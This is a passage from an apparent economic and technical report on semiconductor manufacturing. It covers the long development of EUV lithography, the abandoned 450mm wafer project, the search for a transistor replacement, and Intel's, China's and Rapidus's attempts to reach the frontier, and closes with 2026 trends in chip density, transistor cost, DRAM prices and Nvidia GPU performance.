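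The mirrors lose most of the light. Each has many thin layers whose weak reflections add up, but it still reflects at most 70 percent of the light that hits it. Winston, in the newsletter Frontier, counts about eleven reflections, so at most 0.7 to the eleventh power, or about 2 percent, gets through. If dirt or small flaws lowered each mirror's reflectivity to 65 percent, less than 1 percent would get through. Halving the light roughly doubles the time each exposure takes, and a slow machine may never earn back its price.

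The light source therefore had to be very powerful without dirtying the mirrors. Today's machines vaporise 50,000 tin droplets a second, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024). Masks were another problem, because a defect in a mask can appear on every chip printed from it. In the mid-2000s engineers still could not make the source powerful and durable enough, supply enough flawless masks, make the mirrors last long enough or make the coating on the wafer sensitive enough.

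### Fifteen years late

Few people believed in EUV at first. In 1986, Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese company NTT presented an early image made with EUV light, which was then classed as X-rays. His audience seemed to doubt that anyone could have made it by bending X-rays. The same year, researchers at Bell Laboratories asked the US government for support, and the reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features of 0.1 micrometres. In 1992, the first US national roadmap scheduled that size for 2007.

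Government laboratories in the United States took up the research on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, but the Department of Energy stopped funding it in the mid-1990s. In 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola formed a company, EUV LLC, to continue it. The company agreed to pay the Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley laboratories $250 million over three years. This covered all their costs for the work, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997), and other American firms could join for at least $5 million. Gwyn and Wurm (2008), in *EUV LLC*, report that the programme ran for six years instead of three. Sandia Lab News' *EUVL CRADA extended to 2005* puts the extra funding at up to $65 million.

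The industry as a whole paid to develop several candidates without knowing that EUV would be the one that worked. In 1997 a Sematech task force ranked EUV fourth, behind methods that used X-rays, electrons and ions. Canon had invested heavily in X-rays and Nikon in electron beams. Canon abandoned X-rays in 2001, and Nikon gave up on electron beams in 2005 because its machines would never print wafers fast enough to compete.

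The consortium also faced a political dispute over who could build the machines. *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998) explains that Nikon, which was negotiating for a licence, had half the world lithography market, while American companies had less than a tenth. Critics did not want federal laboratories to help a foreign competitor. Supporters answered that the chip makers were paying and should be free to choose the best manufacturer. The government kept Japanese suppliers out but let ASML join in 1999, after it promised to build a factory in the United States and buy 55 percent of its components there. *National Technology Policy in Global Markets* (Linden, Mowery and Ham Ziedonis, 2000) cites the project as an example of how hard it is to balance political and economic goals. The former head of EUV LLC later blamed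 the exclusion of Japanese firms for the lack of competition in EUV machines.

EUV LLC built a working prototype, but not the machine it had wanted in fabs by 2004. The roadmap had called for a new kind of lithography by 2005. Chip makers instead extended the older method, deep ultraviolet lithography, by printing the finest layers in several passes. This was slow and expensive. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 lithography steps with the older machines and 9 with EUV. But the older method worked, which made EUV less urgent. In 2005 a conference speaker predicted, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." DARPA ended its advanced lithography programme that year, after spending an estimated $1 billion over 14 years.

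Meanwhile, the expected price of a machine rose from $15–20 million in 2001 to $120 million in 2010, when ASML delivered its first pre-production model to Samsung. Canon withdrew in 2009 and Nikon in 2011. ASML then asked its largest customers to share the risk. According to ASML's *Form 6-K* (2012), a filing with the American stock-market regulator, they were to pay €1.38 billion towards research between 2013 and 2017. They also bought 23 percent of the company for €3.85 billion, but ASML passed this money to its other shareholders.

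VerWey describes ASML as short of cash when it received commitments of $4 billion from Intel and $1 billion each from TSMC and Samsung, but ASML told investors that it did not need the cash and wanted to share the risk and the reward. These figures seem to combine research funding with the price of ASML shares, so the amount that went into development was much smaller.

Intel contributed €553 million for 450-millimetre machines and about €276 million for EUV. ASML (2012) announced that TSMC would pay €276 million, which leaves about €275 million for Samsung. The three firms therefore seem to have split the cost of EUV equally, with Intel alone paying for the 450-millimetre machines, although ASML described TSMC's money as covering both.

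Every chip maker could use the results without restriction, so the investors could not keep EUV from their rivals. But they could expect the machines sooner, and their shares gave them part of what ASML earned from other customers. ASML bought its light-source supplier, Cymer, in 2013 and solved the power problem with help from the German laser maker Trumpf, but it still missed its dates. In 2014, Electronics360 reported, ASML promised machines productive enough for volume production in 2016. The first products with EUV-made chips appeared in 2019. Samsung and TSMC made those chips, although Intel had paid for much of the early research.

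ASML has since developed machines with a higher numerical aperture (high NA). Their optics collect light over a wider range of angles, so they can print finer lines at the same wavelength. Intel received the first one at the end of 2023, but TSMC said in 2025 that it did not need them for its A14 process. A customer that can still use older machines has a reason to wait, as in the 2000s.

### Who would have paid for larger wafers?

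A wafer 450 millimetres across has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one. *Is 450mm Dead In The Water?* (LaPedus, 2014) reports that chip makers hoped the larger size would cut costs by 30 percent. To save that much per chip, they could spend at most 2.25 × 0.7, or about 1.6, times as much on processing each wafer. That limit is easiest to meet in steps such as etching, which treat the whole wafer at once. A lithography machine prints one small field after another, so exposing 2.25 times the area takes about 2.25 times as long.

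The saving would also have come only once. Under the 1992 roadmap, the cost of a memory bit was to fall by 29 percent every year. Larger wafers would have delivered about one year of progress at that rate, and would have required redesigning nearly every machine in a fab.

Equipment makers had little reason to pay for that. If a new etching machine handles as many wafers per hour as the old one, it processes 2.25 times as much silicon, so a fab needs only 44 percent as many machines. If each costs 1.6 times as much, the supplier's revenue for the same output of chips falls by 30 percent. The supplier could keep its revenue steady by charging 2.25 times as much, but then the chip maker would save nothing on that machine. ASML did expect extra sales, because chip makers would build new fabs while keeping the old ones. But suppliers had to pay for development first, and SemiWiki notes that they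 had already paid for the move to 300 millimetres.

In 2011 Intel, Samsung, TSMC, IBM and GlobalFoundries set up the Global 450 Consortium (G450C) with New York State. ElectroIQ's *The first 450mm clubhouse* (2011) reports that they planned to spend $4.4 billion over five years, but this included separate work on new nodes for IBM and its partners. eTeknix's *450mm Wafers Likely Won't Happen Anytime Soon* gives a total of $4.8 billion, which probably also includes that work. Fudzilla's *ASML pulls plug on new generation of computer chips* reports about $825 million over five years for the wafer project itself, plus $200 million pledged by the state. Equipment suppliers were to provide slightly more than half of the $825 million, although chip makers would have received most of the benefit.

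At first the project made progress. In September 2013 G450C (2013) expected to receive more than 25 machines that year, and its members wanted trial production in 2016 and full production in 2018. But the project could move only as fast as its slowest supplier, and at the end of 2013 ASML stopped developing its 450-millimetre machine. Demerjian (2013) reported in *ASML stops 450mm dead* that chip makers had been talking about long delays for weeks. Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML Pauses 450 mm Development* reported that ASML's spokesperson had told a consulting firm that the programme was on hold rather than dead, and that its future would depend on customer demand.

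Demand was weak even among the founders. Intel pulled back in 2014, reportedly because it was not using all its existing capacity and had an empty building waiting for equipment. A company in that position gains little from doubling a fab's output. *The State of 450mm Wafers. And Intel Gossip* (McLellan, 2014) reported that in January 2014 G450C still planned for volume production in 2018 or 2019. G450C quietly ended its work in late 2016, when its members decided that the timing was wrong. In an interview for *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (McGrath, 2017), the equipment analyst G. Dan Hutcheson said that the move to 450mm wafers was probably dead for another five to ten years, and that any return would depend on whether equipment makers could agree.

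### The search for a new switch

The Nanoelectronics Research Initiative (NRI) grew out of a 2003 calculation by researchers from the SRC and Intel. They found that heat would limit any switch that moves electrons at about the same point as the silicon transistor. Khan, who studied the initiative from its records and interviews, explains that its founders therefore wanted devices that represent 0 and 1 by something other than electric charge, such as the spin of an electron.

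The SIA first considered an institute with about $600 million a year, most of it from the government. In June 2004 it instead approved a network of university centres to demonstrate a new device by 2020. It hoped the government would pay 90 percent, but no federal money arrived in the first year of research. Intel, Texas Instruments and IBM each sought funding from a state where they had factories or laboratories, and California, Texas and New York helped pay for the first centres. A fourth opened at the University of Notre Dame in 2008. From 2007 to 2012 the government's standards institute, NIST, contributed $2.75 million a year, or about $16 million in total. Member firms paid about $1 million a year each.

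Companies rarely pay much for research that is far from a product. According to Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, the 1994 roadmap called for companies to fund the next two generations, where the methods were mostly known. Universities, government laboratories and consortia were to lead research on the fifth generation and beyond, where many needs had no known solution. Research on a device to replace the transistor belonged to this later stage.

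At first, professors didn't believe that the companies wanted anything so unusual. Jeff Welser of IBM, the first director, told Khan that the professors kept proposing ordinary transistors in new materials because the industry had spent years dismissing their stranger ideas. The centres also measured their own devices in their own ways, and the companies found the results unreliable.

In 2009 the NRI introduced a common test. For each device, researchers had to describe how it would perform a standard function, such as adding two numbers, and estimate the circuit's delay, energy and area. This exposed weaknesses that may not appear when a single switch is measured. For example, a device may use little energy by itself but need a large circuit to perform the function. The estimates were rough because few of the devices had working prototypes.

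Some candidate devices looked promising for complex functions, but none was clearly better than the transistor overall. In 2015 Intel researchers found that the connections between switches accounted for most of the energy use and delay in circuits built from each new device. Even an excellent switch would therefore have helped only a little without new wiring and circuit designs. The NRI had few people to work on these, because chip designers, equipment makers and large buyers of chips were not members. When Khan finished his study in 2017, no device was close to replacing the transistor.

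At modest cost, the initiative steered researchers away from weak ideas, and groups working on other kinds of devices planned to adopt similar tests. But it failed in its goal of finding a replacement.

### Which conditions made the difference?

Four conditions might explain why joint investment works: the physical route to the next step is known, someone will buy the result, the gains reach those who invest, and there are few enough parties to reach agreement.

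| | EUV lithography | 450 mm wafers | Nanoelectronics Research Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known physical route | Yes, by about 1990 | Yes | No |
| Buyer at the end | Several large chip makers | Very few, and they lost interest | None committed |
| Gains reach those who pay | Yes, through machine sales, shares and better chips | Chip makers more than suppliers | Distant and uncertain |
| Few parties | One company in charge of the machine | Nearly all equipment makers had to take part | Few firms, but many others would have had to adapt |

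Larger wafers failed even though they had a known route. Money from customers wasn't enough either, because Intel funded both of ASML's projects under the same agreement and only one succeeded. Nikon's electron beams also show that a route should count as known only if its speed and cost are understood as well as its physics. The NRI is weaker evidence on whether a project can succeed without a known route, because it also lacked a committed buyer and much money. With $600 million a year, it might have found a new switch, or it might have just tested more devices that were no better than the transistor.

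For the larger wafers, the lack of buyers and the uneven gains are hard to separate. With more customers, suppliers could have spread their development costs and might have made a profit even at prices that saved chip makers money.

The number of parties also matters less than it first appears. Winston reports that ASML has 5,100 suppliers, but all of them work towards a machine that one company designs and sells. That machine also fits into an existing fab. A chip maker can use EUV for the finest layers and keep its other equipment, whereas larger wafers required new versions of almost all the equipment at once. Khan likewise describes the new materials that chip makers adopted in the 2000s as modular changes within an existing design. Ease of adoption may therefore also affect whether joint investment succeeds, although in these three cases we can't separate its effect from that of the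 number of parties.

The consequences of waiting also differed. Without EUV, chip makers needed more passes through the older machines at each node, while a fab with 300-millimetre wafers could carry on as before. This may be why companies kept paying for EUV through fifteen years of delays, even though it would have looked like a failure in 2009.

The earlier move from 200 to 300 millimetre wafers is a better comparison. It brought the same 2.25-fold increase in area, affected nearly every machine and left suppliers with much of the cost, yet it succeeded. More chip makers took part, because many more had leading-edge fabs then. So joint investment can succeed without being limited to a few parties, and having many buyers probably helped. But by 2011 suppliers also knew how much that move had cost them, which may have made them less willing to pay for another.

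## Can a firm or a state buy its way to the frontier?

By 2018 EUV machines were on sale to most of the world's chip makers, but the number of companies making the most advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it, kept falling. Intel, China and Japan have each spent heavily to reach the frontier or return to it. By November 2026 this spending had produced results for all three, but none had caught up with TSMC.

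### Why only three firms were left

In August 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process and concentrated on the older processes it already sold. The company had been formed in 2009 from AMD's fabs, and its main owner, a state fund in Abu Dhabi, was a richer backer than most chip makers had. AMD moved its 7-nanometre chips to TSMC. The number of firms with fabs at the frontier had fallen from eight in 2015 to three: TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

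A firm that falls behind tends to stay behind. Latecomers have to sell at lower prices than the first firms did, as in the DRAM market of the 1980s, so they have less to invest in the next node. Production has therefore become concentrated in a few places. Taiwan makes about 59 percent of all wafers produced under contract for other companies, and the United States makes 4 percent, according to *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026). These figures cover both old and new nodes. Bown and Wang (2024) name the risk of this concentration in East Asia and the rise of China's chip makers as two recent worries about the industry.

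### What is experience worth?

A newcomer with enough money can buy machines and hire engineers, but it also needs practice. Chip makers follow an experience curve, on which unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Goldberg and colleagues estimated this percentage from 17,089 responses to a quarterly survey of fabless firms, which design chips and pay foundries to make them. The responses run from 2004 to 2019 and cover about a fifth of the wafers that fabless firms bought worldwide. They give the foundry's country but not its name, so the economists treated each country as a single producer.

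They first estimated how buyers respond to prices. They then worked back from prices to costs, allowing for foundries that sell cheaply at first to gain experience. Finally they related these costs to wages, the complexity of the chips and past production. Leaving out the other factors, the result is

cost is proportional to experience^(−0.36)

experience = own output at this node + 0.18 × own output at other nodes + 0.14 × other countries' output at this node

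Doubling a foundry's experience cuts its cost by about 22 percent (2^(−0.36) ≈ 0.78), with a 95 percent confidence interval of 16 to 28 percent.

Suppose a leader has made a million wafers at a node and a newcomer in another country has made 100,000, and neither has made anything else. The newcomer learns from the leader's output as well as its own, so it has the experience of having made about 240,000 wafers, and its costs are about 1.7 times the leader's. If it could learn nothing from the leader, its costs would be 2.3 times the leader's.

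The economists used the same model to estimate subsidies, attributing to government support the cost differences between countries that remained after accounting for wages, complexity and experience. After these adjustments, costs were on average 6.8 percent lower in Japan than in Taiwan, 6.6 percent lower in Korea, 6.3 percent lower in China and 4.3 percent lower in the United States. Support on this scale would cover only a small part of the newcomer's 70 percent disadvantage. Subsidies can accomplish more over time, because lower prices attract orders and the extra production lowers later costs. A related paper by Thurk, Goldberg and colleagues, *Industrial Subsidies When There Is Learning-by-Doing*, finds that learning amplifies subsidies in this way but that international competition for buyers weakens the effect.

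The subsidy estimates are the weaker part of the study, because any unmeasured advantage, such as cheap electricity or better management, would also count as a subsidy. The estimated learning rate is 4.5 percent if foundries learn only from their own output at the same node, and 12 percent if their experience at other nodes counts too. The evidence for learning across borders is that followers enter at lower prices than the leaders did. At the 90-nanometre node, for example, China started well below Taiwan and Japan. Early subsidies could also explain this, as the economists acknowledge, and so could better machines bought from the same suppliers. In the first version of the paper, from July 2024, Goldberg and colleagues found less learning by doing than is commonly believed, so the estimate is not settled. The data also end before the newest nodes, where a late entrant may be at a greater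 disadvantage.

### Intel: tools and experience, but few customers

Intel had decades of experience, access to the best machines and a guaranteed customer in its own processor business, but it lost its lead when its 10-nanometre process arrived years late. Its recovery plan depends on a process called 18A and on making chips for other companies.

In April 2025 Intel (2025) announced that its 18A process was in risk production, the small early runs in which a manufacturer removes defects, and would reach volume production that year. It also said that several customers intended to build test chips on the next node, 14A, though a test chip commits a customer to very little. A new node costs billions of dollars before it earns anything, and three months later Intel warned investors that it might pause or abandon 14A if it could not win a significant outside customer.

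Intel found new investors before it found any such customer. Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC* reports that the US government took a 10 percent stake in August 2025 and that Nvidia then invested $5 billion. The government's money was largely grants it had already promised. Neither investment was an order for wafers, and Nvidia had sold a quarter of its stake by the end of September 2026.

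Intel sells its own processors made on 18A, but its progress with outside customers is harder to judge. On 18 November 2026, its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told a conference that Intel had just signed its first outside customer for 18A. ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026) notes that he did not name the customer or give the size of the deal, and that Intel issued no press release or filing about it. The customer chose 18A-P, a variant that entered risk production only in June 2026. The customer may not be new, since trade publications reported in October 2025 that Intel was making an AI chip for Microsoft on 18A or 18A-P.

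Tan also said 18A's yield was about 70 percent, up from "horrible" levels when he took over in March 2025. Yield depends on the size of the chip, which he did not specify, so the figure is hard to compare with other companies' yields. Raising a chip's yield from 70 to 90 percent would lower the cost of each working chip by a further 22 percent.

Intel has not carried out its threat to drop 14A. AktienCheck's *Intel Aktie* reports that Intel plans a first product in 2027 and volume production in 2028, and hopes to match TSMC's technology in its own chips by the end of 2027 or in 2028. Intel may gain customers because large buyers are struggling to get enough capacity at TSMC, but their orders would be evidence of a chip shortage as much as of Intel's recovery.

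### China: customers and money, but no EUV

China's government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and added larger ones in 2019 and 2024. The three funds have a combined capital of nearly 690 billion yuan, or somewhat under $100 billion. Provinces and cities have spent more, although nobody has a reliable total.

This spending may not be exceptional relative to the economy. Goldberg and colleagues counted support announced between 2010 and 2022 and compared it with average annual GDP. Korea's support came to $51 for every $1,000 of GDP and China's to $42. But the Korean figure implies a total of about $76 billion, of which $72 billion comes from the Korean New Deal, a broad recovery programme. Most of the Chinese figure is one consultancy's estimate of provincial spending. The comparison also counts money when governments announce it, possibly years before anyone receives it.

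China has tried to build a chip industry since the 1960s, with much less success than Japan, Korea or Taiwan. Goldberg and colleagues favour the political scientist Minnich's explanation that, until the 2010s, China's own demand for chips was too small to persuade foreign companies to trade their technology for access to its market. By the time the market had grown, the United States and its allies were restricting the technology. The Dutch government has never let ASML deliver an EUV machine to China, and since 2022 American rules have also restricted many other advanced tools.

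China's leading foundry, SMIC, has therefore had to make its most advanced chips with deep ultraviolet machines, printing the finest layers in several passes. In September 2023 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found a processor that SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre-class process. TSMC had been selling such chips since 2018. In December 2025 TechInsights identified a denser SMIC process in another Huawei phone, but judged it well short of the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung.

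These chips are real products, but they are expensive to make. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for comparable nodes and had less than a third of its yield. If those are prices per wafer, a working chip from SMIC would have cost the buyer more than four times as much as one from TSMC. A year later the newspaper reported a yield of close to 40 percent for Huawei's newest AI chips, double the level of a year before. SMIC's yield problem is specific to advanced nodes. In the survey that Goldberg and colleagues used, every buyer of Chinese wafers between 2005 and 2008 reported yields above 75 percent, mostly on older technology.

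American sanctions prevent Huawei from ordering advanced chips from TSMC, so it has little choice but to pay SMIC. Export controls have deprived SMIC of tools, but they have also given it a captive customer, which Intel lacked.

The controls have also made the Chinese government willing to pay almost any price for a domestic EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers. It generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about nine years to get from its first pre-production machine to products. China's engineers may need less time because they know that the method works and can study existing machines, but they also have to replace ASML's suppliers of mirrors and lasers.

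### Japan: tools and a licence, but no experience

Japanese companies held about half of the world chip market in the late 1980s and hold about a tenth today. In 2022 the Japanese government backed a new company, Rapidus, to make 2-nanometre chips, although Japan had stopped making advanced logic chips years earlier. Rapidus licensed the process from IBM, which had demonstrated it in the laboratory but does not mass-produce chips.

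The Japanese state is paying for nearly all of Rapidus. It had provided ¥2.6 trillion by June 2026, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026), a Taiwanese report that cites the broadcaster NHK. Rapidus (2026) lists 32 private investors, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, which together put in ¥167.6 billion, about a fifteenth as much. Tech Times' *Rapidus Gets ¥150B as Japan Shifts From Chip Subsidies to Direct Ownership* (2026) forecasts that government support will pass ¥3 trillion (roughly $19 billion) by the end of the 2027 financial year. The state also holds a "golden share", which lets it veto major decisions.

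So far Rapidus has met its technical milestones. It opened a pilot line with EUV equipment in April 2025 and showed working transistors that July. EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company still planned to begin mass production in the second half of the 2027 financial year, between October 2027 and March 2028. Working transistors are little evidence of yield, however, because a chip contains billions of transistors and most of them have to work.

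Rapidus wants to start with 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within a year. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan’s government and private investors* puts the investment this requires at around ¥4 trillion. Even at full output, the company would need more than three years to match the leader's million wafers in the earlier example, and it has no older nodes to learn from. In February 2026, it was talking to more than 60 potential customers, but in July, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) found that none had committed to buying in volume.

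Rapidus hopes to attract buyers with speed, by processing wafers one at a time instead of in batches. Jacobs (2026), in *Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip plans*, questions whether this can be economical at high volumes. He also notes that the largest foundries invest tens of billions of dollars every year. At that rate, they spend in a year or so what Rapidus needs in total.

### Failure or slow progress?

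| | Announced | Achieved | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 14A in volume in 2028 | Own processors on 18A; one unnamed outside customer, for 18A-P | Large outside customers |
| China | Working chips from a domestic EUV machine by 2028 | 7-nanometre-class chips on sale since 2023, at high cost | EUV machines |
| Rapidus | 2-nanometre mass production by March 2028 | Pilot line and working transistors | Experience and committed customers |

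Earlier latecomers reached the frontier with state support, but they needed decades and much foreign help. Taiwan's government opened a pilot plant in the 1970s with technology from the American company RCA. TSMC grew out of that programme in 1987 and took about thirty more years to overtake Intel. Korea's three main chip makers formed 22 technology alliances with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. The American industry had a different advantage in its early years, when the armed forces were a major customer and bought 72 percent of all integrated circuits in 1965.

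By that standard, it is too early to say that any of the three efforts has failed. Money has produced results that many people doubted were possible, above all at SMIC. But a company can keep improving without catching up, because the frontier moves too. TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in volume in late 2025, so Rapidus will be about two years behind even if it keeps to its schedule. TSMC's A14 process is due to follow in 2028. To close the gap, Rapidus would have to develop its next nodes faster than TSMC, with less money and less experience.

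Spending seems to work much faster when it goes to a firm that already has experience and customers. Goldberg (2024) observed that TSMC's subsidised plant in Arizona was reportedly on track to meet its production targets for 2025, contrary to many predictions. TSMC already had customers and had mastered the process it brought to the plant. A government that mainly wants advanced chips made on its own territory can therefore get them sooner by paying an established leader. Japan is doing this too, and TSMC has promised to upgrade its plants there. But this approach leaves a country dependent on the same company as before.

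None of the three efforts has yet raised the highest transistor density available to buyers. They can add capacity and give TSMC a competitive reason to move faster. They would matter more to the trend if TSMC were delayed as Intel was at 10 nanometres, because only a firm already close behind could then keep density rising.

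## Where do the trends stand in 2026?

N2, TSMC's newest node in volume production, fits about 20 percent more logic into a given area than the node before it. For decades, a new node had roughly doubled density. AI chips have still been getting more than 50 percent faster each year, because their designers can also use more silicon, more power, numbers with fewer bits and better circuits.

### Logic density

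TSMC publishes the gain in logic density at each node. It reports that N7 has three times the density of N16. TSMC's *Logic* puts N5 at about 1.84 times the density of N7. TSMC also reports that N3E, an improved version of its first 3-nanometre process, has about 1.6 times the density of N5, and that N2P, a faster version of N2 with the same design rules, has 1.2 times the density of N3E.

| Node | Volume production | Density relative to previous row | Growth per year |
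|---|---|---|---|
| N16 | 2015 | | |
| N7 | 2018 | 3 | 44% |
| N5 | 2020 | 1.84 | 36% |
| N3E | 2023 | 1.6 | 17% |
| N2 | 2025 | 1.2 | 10% |
| A14 | 2028 (planned) | more than 1.2 | at least 6% |

Until 2018, density grew slightly faster than the Moore's law pace of 41 percent a year, or a doubling every two years. At the 2023 to 2025 rate, doubling takes more than seven years.

TSMC is also adding smaller steps between its main nodes. A16, which moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, offers up to 10 percent more density than N2P. The VLSI Symposium's conference preview, *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026), gave the fourth quarter of 2026 for mass production, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reported that A16 had slipped to 2027. TSMC (2026) announced N2U for 2028, with 2 to 3 percent more logic density than N2P, and A13 for 2029,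 which reduces the area of an A14 design by 6 percent. Even with these more frequent nodes, density would grow only about 6 percent a year from N2 to A13.

Intel and Samsung trail TSMC in transistor density. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* cites TechInsights estimates of about 313 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's N2, 238 million for Intel's 18A and 231 million for Samsung's 2-nanometre process. The estimates depend on which circuits the analysts assume, but the gap is wide.

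### On-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking

Density improves less for a complete chip than for its logic alone. TSMC claims that N2P has 1.15 times the chip density of N3E for a design that is 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analogue circuits. SRAM, the fast memory beside a processor's logic, has almost stopped shrinking.

TSMC's smallest SRAM cell, which stores one bit, shrank from about 0.07 square micrometres at N16 to 0.027 at N7 and 0.021 at N5. At N3E it was still 0.021, and WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) concluded that SRAM scaling seemed to have "completely collapsed". The cell is the same size at N2, according to TSMC's *Memory*.

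The memory as a whole did get somewhat denser. The trade journalist Dave Lammers reports 38.1 megabits per square millimetre at N2, up from 32 at N5, or about 3.5 percent growth a year. LaPedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, explains that TSMC attached more cells to each shared wire, which reduced the space needed for the circuits around them. This can't go on for long, because even if cells of 0.021 square micrometres covered the whole area, it would hold about 48 megabits per square millimetre, only a quarter more than N2 already does. A different 2-nanometre design that TSMC presented at the VLSI Symposium (2026) reached 37.4 megabits per square millimetre.

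### Does a transistor still get cheaper?

TSMC does not publish its wafer prices. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated in 2020 that a wafer cost about $4,000 at N16, $9,300 at N7 and $17,000 at N5. Press reports have since given about $20,000 for N3 and $30,000 for N2. Dividing the rise in price by the rise in logic density gives the change in price per transistor:

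| Step | Wafer price | Logic density | Price per logic transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | × 2.3 | × 3 | −22% |
| N7 to N5 | × 1.8 | × 1.84 | −1% |
| N5 to N3E | × 1.2 | × 1.6 | −26% |
| N3E to N2 | × 1.5 | × 1.2 | +25% |

The total change since N7 is more reliable than the individual steps, because an error in the estimate for N5 would make one step look worse and the next look better. On these figures, the price per logic transistor fell by about 9 percent between 2018 and 2025, or little more than 1 percent a year. The price per bit of SRAM rose by nearly half from N5 to N2, because the wafer price rose by about three-quarters while memory density rose by a fifth.

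Manufacturers and their customers have disagreed for more than a decade about whether the cost per transistor is still falling. In 2017 Intel claimed that its cost per transistor was still falling and would fall again at 10 nanometres. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2022 that chips were no longer going down in price. In 2023 Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, estimated that the cost per transistor had been flat since the 28-nanometre node of about 2012.

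Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between the maker's cost and the buyer's price. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, rose from about 48 percent in 2018 to about 60 percent in 2025. If these company-wide margins applied to N7 and N2, the manufacturing cost per logic transistor would have fallen by about 30 percent over those seven years, or 5 percent a year, far less than the 29 percent a year in the 1992 roadmap. Manufacturing has also become harder. Dick James, in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, attributes higher costs at 3 nanometres to layers that need several EUV exposures. For N3E, TSMC returned to single exposures on some layers and gave up some density.

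A newer transistor that costs the same as its predecessor can still be worth more because it uses less energy. TSMC says that N2P needs 36 percent less power than N3E at the same speed. Data centres may pay more per transistor for that saving, but it does not restore the falling cost per component that Moore originally predicted.

### An earlier argument over processor prices

Economists had a related dispute about Intel's processors in the 2010s. The official US producer price index showed microprocessor prices falling rapidly until the mid-2000s and much more slowly afterwards. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued that the measurement method had created much of this slowdown.

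The official index tracked the price of each model over time. Suppose a processor sells for $300, and a year later a new one that is twice as fast also sells for $300. If the old model's price drops to $150, the index shows prices halving. But if the old model stays at $300 until Intel withdraws it, the index shows no change, even though buyers get twice the speed for their money. Byrne and his co-authors found that Intel had moved towards keeping the prices of old models fixed. Their hedonic index, which estimates statistically how much buyers pay for performance, fell by around 40 percent a year between the late 2000s and 2013, while the official index fell by less than 10 percent a year.

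In later work, published in 2017 and 2018, Flamm argued that the slowdown was largely real, because manufacturing costs and the measurable features of processors had also been improving more slowly. A hedonic index depends on how performance is measured. If the benchmark uses every core, the index includes gains that many ordinary programs can't use. The data in this dispute end before the AI boom, when Intel still led the industry, so they are no guide to prices today. Like the hedonic indexes, estimates for AI chips depend on which kind of performance is measured.

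### DRAM: slow progress and a shortage

DRAM stores each bit as charge in a small capacitor. The cells are hard to shrink further because each capacitor has to hold enough charge for the chip to read it reliably. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2024 that density had once risen about 100-fold per decade (58 percent a year) but had only doubled in the most recent decade (7 percent a year). The 1992 roadmap scheduled 16-gigabit chips for 2007, but manufacturers did not reach that capacity in volume until more than a decade after that date.

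When technology lowers costs this slowly, swings in supply and demand dominate the price. Reuters reported in December 2025 that AI was driving a supply crisis in memory chips. AI chips use HBM, which takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, according to the memory maker Micron. Each bit of HBM produced on a wafer moved from ordinary DRAM therefore replaces about three bits of ordinary DRAM.

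In January 2026 the market-research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 55 to 60 percent in the first quarter, and it soon raised the forecast to more than 90 percent. DRAM prices once fell by 30 percent a year. At that rate, the first forecast increase would undo about 15 months of price declines and the second nearly two years. Past shortages ended once high prices had paid for new fabs, so the 2026 price rise reflects demand more than technology, and it is less likely to last than the slow growth in density.

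### How fast AI chips improve

The most detailed evidence on AI hardware covers Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which now do most AI computing. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming, Flamm and colleagues (2026) collected specifications for all 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025, and launch prices for 68 of them. They fitted a constant annual growth rate to each quantity.

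A GPU's speed depends on the number format, which is how many bits it uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they need smaller circuits and less memory. Since 2017, Nvidia's chips have had Tensor Cores, units that multiply blocks of numbers in one step. The study uses the Tensor Core speed for every format that a chip's Tensor Cores support. Newer Tensor Cores can run up to twice as fast on sparse data, in which at least two of every four numbers are zero.

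| All data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.4 years | 41% |
| 16-bit speed, sparse data | 73% | 1.3 years | 50% |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.7 years | 31% |
| 32-bit speed, sparse data | 61% | 1.5 years | 40% |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.3 years | 9% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years | 8% |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 years | |
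| Rated power | 5% | 15 years | |

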